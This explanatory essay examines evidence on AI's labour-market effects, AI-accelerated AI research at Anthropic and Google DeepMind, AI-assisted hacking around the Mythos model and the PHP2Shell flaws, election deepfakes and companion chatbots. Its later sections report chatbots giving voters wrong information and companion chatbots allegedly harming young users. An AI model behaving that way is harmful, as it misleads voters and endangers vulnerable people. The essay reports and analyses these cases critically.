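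Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell 11% while their employment elsewhere grew, leaving it 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

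The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% and has since grown by four percentage points, to 19%.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers in similar jobs whose employers did or did not encourage chatbot use. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time on average. The effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out anything larger than 1%.

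| Study | Comparison | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (US) | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | Anything else that hits exposed jobs harder |
| Humlum and Vestergaard (Denmark) | Workers whose employers do and do not encourage chatbots | Effects that spread to firms without AI; changes after 2024 |

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates cover people who had jobs in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, so those estimates are poor evidence about graduates whom firms decided not to hire in 2026.

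### One fall in hiring, several explanations

Critics objected to the Stanford study as soon as it came out, according to Fortune (2026). The main rival explanation is interest rates. Starting in March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 5%. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and many of their jobs are highly exposed to AI. Companies that need to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which most hurts people looking for their first job. Higher interest rates could therefore reduce hiring, mainly of young people and in exposed occupations, even if AI had no effect.

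AI could produce the same pattern, because junior staff do more of the simple, standardised work that language models are good at, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several arguments against the rival explanation. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Employment fell mostly in jobs where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people tend to use it as a helper. They also argue that interest rates wouldn't explain the difference between age groups. That argument seems weaker, because a firm that stops hiring keeps its experienced staff whatever its reason for stopping.

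Other results in the same study weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean that graduates are struggling for another reason, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge taught at university. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK starting in 2022. ChatGPT cannot explain any decline before its release on November 30 of that year.

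It also seems odd that a tool only a tenth of workers use every day could have had such a large effect. Employers may be acting on forecasts. Hiring a junior accountant is partly an investment, because the firm spends a year or two on training and hopes to benefit later. A firm that expects AI to do the work by 2028 may stop recruiting now, whether or not it has bought any AI. In that case a prediction about AI would be causing the missing jobs, and some of them might come back if AI fell short of expectations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that this kind of anticipation is a problem for studies that compare firms with and without AI, as is the fact that firms choose whether to adopt it.

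AI may also change employment in the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and AI leads 50 people to move from exposed jobs to the others. The groups now have 950 and 1,050 members, so the measured gap is 1 − 950/1,050, or about 9.5%, even though only 5% of the exposed group moved and nobody lost work.

AI probably explains some of the gap's recent widening in the US, since interest rates have become a worse explanation each year and models have become much better, but it probably explains little of what happened in the first year. No study has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern, not estimating AI's effect.

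### Inside the AI companies

The companies that make AI models should be the quickest to adopt them. Their staff can use a new model months before its release, they know how to use it well, and their employers give it access to internal systems that a bank or hospital might keep closed.

Anthropic let a team from METR study its internal data between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that an index combining scores from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure ranged from 1.1 to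 2.9 with other methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that guess means progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training.

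Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Released models aren't clear evidence either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, a well-informed forecaster underpredicted this effect of AI.

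The effect on the researchers themselves must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and only the methods have sped up. Let c be the normal rate of progress from compute and m the normal rate from methods. If the total doubles while c stays the same, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of

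(2(c + m) − c)/m = 2 + c/m

If compute and methods used to contribute equally, the factor for progress in methods is 3. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling progress in methods without more experiments would take nine times (3²) as much research labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

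Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate well. But people have badly misjudged such speed-ups before, and the estimate depends on her assumption about experiments. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the ninefold figure would fall to about five. Either way, most of the speed-up in individual work does not reach the final result, even at a company that uses AI intensively, as the bottleneck formula implies when experiments are the slow step.

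Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research among its main findings. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

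The two companies may be in different positions. Anthropic may have had stronger models or a better way of using them. Google DeepMind may have been more limited by something that faster coding doesn't help with, such as computing power for experiments. Its report also covers the period only up to October, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more releases.

METR, Google DeepMind and Kavukcuoglu may also be describing different things. METR compared benchmark scores from two periods, while Google DeepMind assessed the whole research process. Kavukcuoglu was partly describing the release schedule, which can speed up without any change in the capability trend. The four Gemini 4 models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are more like versions of one advance than four separate advances.

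Google DeepMind's report and the company's chief could both be right about the same months. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that the company's progress would have slowed to 70% of its old rate without AI, and that AI brings it back to 100%. An index of capabilities would show no acceleration, although AI would be responsible for 30% of the progress. METR's comparison likewise measures how much faster Anthropic is than it used to be, so METR had to estimate AI's share of the speedup separately.

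All the parties have reasons to favour one description. A company chief giving a newspaper interview wants to sound successful, and a company writing a safety report has to show that risks are under control. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. This assessment is the best evidence available because METR is an outside organisation that had access to internal data and took no payment. But it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

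### Effects that the figures would miss

Some effects may be too small or too recent for anyone to detect. Suppose growth in US productivity varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ percentage points, and AI adds d points every year. A statistician who knew the old trend exactly would have to wait about

(2σ/d)² years

for the difference to reach two standard errors. If σ is 1, the gain that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect, 0.7 points a year, would take about eight years to detect. Acemoglu's, at 0.07 points, would take about 800. An extra ten points a year would be obvious in the first year. The data so far therefore show that AI hasn't caused explosive growth yet, but they can't settle the argument among economists who expect modest gains. The hidden investment behind the J-curve makes a modest gain even harder to see.

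US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise has causes other than AI, because it began before many people were using generative AI.

GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from AI. About half of US adults used AI outside work in 2025, mainly to find information and to write. If someone who would have paid a lawyer $300 for a letter gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, that person is $300 better off, but GDP may fall. GDP also doesn't count the free time an employee gains by using AI to finish work early. It does count the cost of building a data centre in the year of construction, even if nobody finds a profitable use for the building.

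The main difficulty in measuring AI's effects is that nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI leaves out anything that affects both groups equally, including effects of AI itself. Suppose AI directly eliminates 5% of exposed jobs, while the data-centre boom raises interest rates and eliminates a further 1% of jobs in every occupation. The comparison would show only the 5% loss. The error would be larger if higher rates hurt building workers most. Few of their tasks are exposed to AI, so they belong to the less exposed group, and their job losses would narrow the gap between the groups and make AI seem less damaging than it was.

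## Security and social harms as capabilities rise

People try to stop predicted attacks, which they rarely do with predicted economic growth. If an attack never comes, either the warning was wrong or the preparations worked. Governments and companies prepared hard for AI-assisted hacking and somewhat for AI deception in elections, but hardly at all for chatbots that young people treat as friends.

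### A model held back from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy think tank IAPS urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk.

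Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treated finding a flaw as a separate skill from turning a known flaw into a working attack. To measure the ability to build attacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

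The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

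The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that the model was more capable than earlier ones. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The networks it had broken into were vulnerable, so this is another example of the measurement gap.

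Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. It had forecast a big increase in successful attacks only if such abilities became widely available and defenders did not repair flaws much faster. If attacks did not rise because access stayed restricted or repairs sped up, that would not show that Epoch AI had misjudged Mythos.

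### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026) reports that details leaked on 20 October, before the planned announcement, and that the PHP project released an emergency fix the next day. Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes the mass patching that followed around the world.

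The fix came after the first attempts but before any known large-scale attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Banks in Japan had gone offline, apparently as a precaution, in which case their customers lost service because of the warning rather than an attack.

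On 26 October there was still no sign of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attacks had succeeded only against decoys, servers that researchers deliberately leave vulnerable to watch attackers. One security company had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws but then withdrew the claim.

An assessment made before 30 October would have missed the first known victims. That day, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reported that a suspected China-linked group had used AI to help it take control of 25 servers. Nearly all were firewalls, which guard a network's edge, and several had links to the US government. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026), published the same day, reported more than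 22 million potentially affected systems online, but no compromised sites among those running WordPress, the publishing software. The 25 servers are a tiny share of the 22 million systems, but a government firewall is far more valuable to a spy than a typical website.

The main reason there was no mass attack in the first week seems to be that the flaws were hard to exploit, rather than that they were patched quickly. Most decoy machines were not compromised either, although nobody had patched them. The security company GreyNoise ran many of these decoys, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both by one attacker. The true success rate could be higher than one in 100,000, because some of those attempts may have hit machines that were never vulnerable.

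Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, attributed the outcome so far to luck. He noted that the publicly circulating attack programs did not work, and that two security companies with working ones had kept them private. He also hoped the hype had helped people get support for urgent repairs. Those repairs probably mattered more as time went on, since many owners of real servers had installed the fix by the time GreyNoise saw its first successful attack, a week after the fix came out.

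In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. People who expected a mass attack within days were wrong about the speed, but their advice to patch at once could still have been right, because on 21 October nobody knew how long attackers would need.

### More flaws and more break-ins

One month's emergency is weak evidence of the longer trend. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, the insurance journalist Martin Hinton (2026) reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. The number of published software flaws rose 105% in a year, which Talos attributes to AI searching through decades of old code, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 37%.

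Someone who assumed that attacks grow in step with known flaws would therefore have predicted almost three times the actual increase. The ratio of listed to published flaws fell by a third (1.37/2.05 ≈ 0.67), even though more flaws were listed. Talos explains that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same one against many organisations. The list counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so it is a poor measure of harm. It also lags behind attacks, because officials add a flaw only after they have evidence of one.

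Talos expects the surge in flaws to end once AI has worked through the old code and developers use AI to check new code before releasing it. But the flaws found so far are serious. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of those discovered by AI would let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are exploited as well as how fast they are found.

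Counts of breaches measure the harm that people feared more directly. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies at the end of November. The companies reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier, and many blamed AI. Some had no capacity for new victims. The British prime minister said that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government reported AI attacks on its own systems.

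AI's part in this is uncertain. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked from July to September. Even if none of those incidents would have happened without AI, they would have raised the total by only about 9% (8/92). Attackers may have used AI much more after September, or investigators may often miss it, since using AI to find a flaw need not leave a trace in the attack. Security companies may also be too quick to blame AI, because doing so helps sell their services, but a company that turns customers away does have more work than it can handle.

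The April warnings therefore look roughly right about the direction of harm but too pessimistic about a sudden mass attack. It is too early to tell whether they were right about the size of AI's contribution.

### Deception in elections

Countries with almost half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to spread convincing lies on a large scale during the campaigns. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The forecast of AI's capabilities was correct, since almost anyone could by then produce a realistic picture or a copy of a politician's voice in minutes. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

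The predicted flood of AI-made election deception did not come in 2024. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases in the UK's general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a public database and found no intent to deceive in half of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to make without AI.

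These counts cover only fakes that somebody noticed, and they miss most of what people send in private messages. Stockwell and colleagues found no evidence that AI deception had changed a result, but researchers had no good way to measure small effects on votes. A shift of half a percentage point would not show up in ordinary election data.

The response to the warnings must have stopped some fakes, but it probably doesn't fully explain why there was no flood of them. Twenty technology companies promised in February 2024 to fight deceptive AI content, and US regulators declared robocalls with AI voices illegal. Meta's image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of American candidates in the month before the presidential election. But people could also download image generators with no such limits, and those did not produce a flood either.

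A better explanation is that false stories were already abundant. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued this in *Misinformation reloaded?* in October 2023, before most of the elections. They reasoned that most people pay such stories little attention and that those who seek them out already find plenty. In the terms used for jobs and firms, the bottleneck task is getting the attention and trust of someone who might change their mind, not making up the story.

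AI may yet get better at persuading people. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier researchers had found for political advertisements. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to the chatbot.

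By the 2026 midterms, some voters were starting such conversations themselves. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that when a nonprofit tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting, 14% of their October answers were wrong or out of date. The error rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

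The warnings of 2024 were mostly about people using AI to lie. But a chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline without anyone intending to deceive, and the voter who asked has a reason to trust the answer. Nobody has counted how many people missed a vote this way, so the test shows how harm could occur but not how much has occurred.

### Chatbots as friends

People can grow attached to chatbots that are not very capable. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. A forecaster could not have predicted from mathematics or programming scores how many teenagers would use it, or for how many hours a day.

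Few forecasters considered AI companionship. AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 had no question about it. The scenario *AI 2027* is an exception. In it, about 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend by July 2027.

Use has spread quickly. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

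That finding does not show that companions make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. In an invented group of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others try a companion.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 150 | 150 |
| Not lonely | 175 | 525 |
| Share who are lonely | 46% | 22% |

In this example, users are twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the companion has no effect on anyone. Even if it cured a fifth of the lonely users, 37% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would still find more loneliness among users than non-users. A survey would also find this if companions did serious damage.

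Gallup also found that about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of its users, so most users have human friends as well. The survey cannot show whether they see those friends less often than they would without the companion.

Experiments are better at separating cause from correlation, but the results so far are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion, about as much as after talking to another person. Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and saw less of others. The researchers randomised the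 kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so the link with heavy use is again only a correlation. A companion could comfort people for an evening and still isolate them over a year, but no trial has lasted long enough to test this.

The most serious claims of harm are in court records. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued. The company and Google, which had close ties to it, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Some users of any service with millions of young users will die for unrelated reasons, so the number of lawsuits cannot show how much risk a companion chatbot adds. The conversations in a particular case are more informative because they can show, for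 example, how a chatbot responded when a child was in distress.

Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, only after these cases. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Anthropic and the companies in Project Glasswing had tried to act before AI hacking caused damage, partly because results on hacking benchmarks had alarmed them, but no comparable measure existed for children's attachment to chatbots.

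### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Adaptation can make a good forecast look bad. A *self-defeating forecast* leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. The warning describes the harm expected if nobody responds, but people later see only the harm that remained after the response.

Suppose a security agency warns that attackers will break into 100 of a country's 1,000 hospitals. After the warning, 900 hospitals install a repair, and attackers break into 9 of them. Attackers also break into 10 of the 100 hospitals that did not install it. A fair test of the warning compares protected targets with unprotected ones. Here, 10% of the unrepaired hospitals suffered a break-in, the rate that the agency predicted, compared with 1% of the repaired ones. A newspaper that compared the forecast of 100 with the total of 19 would wrongly conclude that the agency had exaggerated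 fivefold.

Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't can also suggest that a warning was exaggerated. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new date. Very little went wrong. Many people credited the spending, but the economist John Quiggin observed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Some of them probably benefited from repairs by software makers elsewhere, but the comparison still suggests that much of the work was unnecessary.

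The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supported the case for repairing known software flaws. It spread around the world two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. The UK's National Audit Office found that every infected organisation in the health service was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

Such comparisons can also mislead. Hospitals that install repairs late may also have weaker passwords and fewer security staff, which would make the repair look more effective than it was. The PHP case has the same problem. The Hacker News explains that firewalls were easier targets because devices on the same software version are identical and many run outdated software. The breached firewalls and intact WordPress sites therefore don't show that website owners had patched faster.

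Attackers also adapt. If they move from protected targets to unprotected ones, the gap in harm between the two groups grows even when the total harm stays the same. Talos also warns that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw by studying its published fix. Publishing a fix would then endanger people who are slow to install it.

Random assignment would remove the first trap. Large software companies already send out updates in stages, and they could choose the order by lottery and compare the number of break-ins among early and late recipients. The average wait would not have to increase. For AI companions, researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access under Character.AI's age limit, with 18-year-olds, who kept it, before and after the change. If many of the 17-year-olds lied about their age or moved to another service, the comparison would understate any effect.

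### Harms that are rare and very large

People who worry most about AI have a strong reply to this. They fear a disaster that might happen once in decades, so we would expect a few calm years even if they are right.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a disaster has the same chance of happening each year. After n years without one, the highest yearly chance that would still leave a 5% probability of such a calm record is

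1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the yearly risk of a severe harm is constant, the 95% upper confidence limit on that risk is 63% after three years without one, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Three years without such a harm therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk that almost everyone would find unacceptable.

A few years without an incident are little help in telling one small risk from another. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of an incident is either 1% or 0.1%, and considers each equally likely. After four years without an incident, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 49%. If the two figures were instead 50% and 5%, the same four years would cut the probability of the higher one to 7%.

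So the reply defends forecasts that gave a small chance of catastrophe, but not forecasts that AI fakes would swamp the 2024 elections or that criminals would break into PHP websites everywhere within days, because those were about common events on a short schedule. Nor is the reply evidence that a catastrophe is likely. When a record fits both a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, people who prefer the higher figure need some other reason for it.

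Records of smaller harms can supply part of that reason if small and large incidents have similar causes. In many fields, incident sizes follow a power law, in which the share of incidents that do at least k times the minimum damage is k^(−α). The larger the exponent α, the rarer large incidents are. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million.

| α | Expected incidents a year costing at least $1 billion |
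|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.03, or one in about 30 years |

If α stays the same and small incidents double, as some companies in the Reuters survey reported for breaches, the expected number of huge ones doubles too. AI could also change α itself, for instance by letting one group attack thousands of targets at once. The number of ordinary break-ins could then stay flat while the risk of an enormous one grew. The NotPetya attack in 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate, and the number of incidents in earlier years would have been little help in predicting it.

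For hacking, the time defenders take to repair a flaw is a more useful warning sign than the number of calm months. Rapid7 found that attackers were using serious new flaws within three days on average. The group that breached the firewalls in October combined the PHP flaws with one in the Linux operating system. Arghire (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*, reported the firewall maker's fix for the Linux flaw on 25 November, almost four weeks after the attacks became public.
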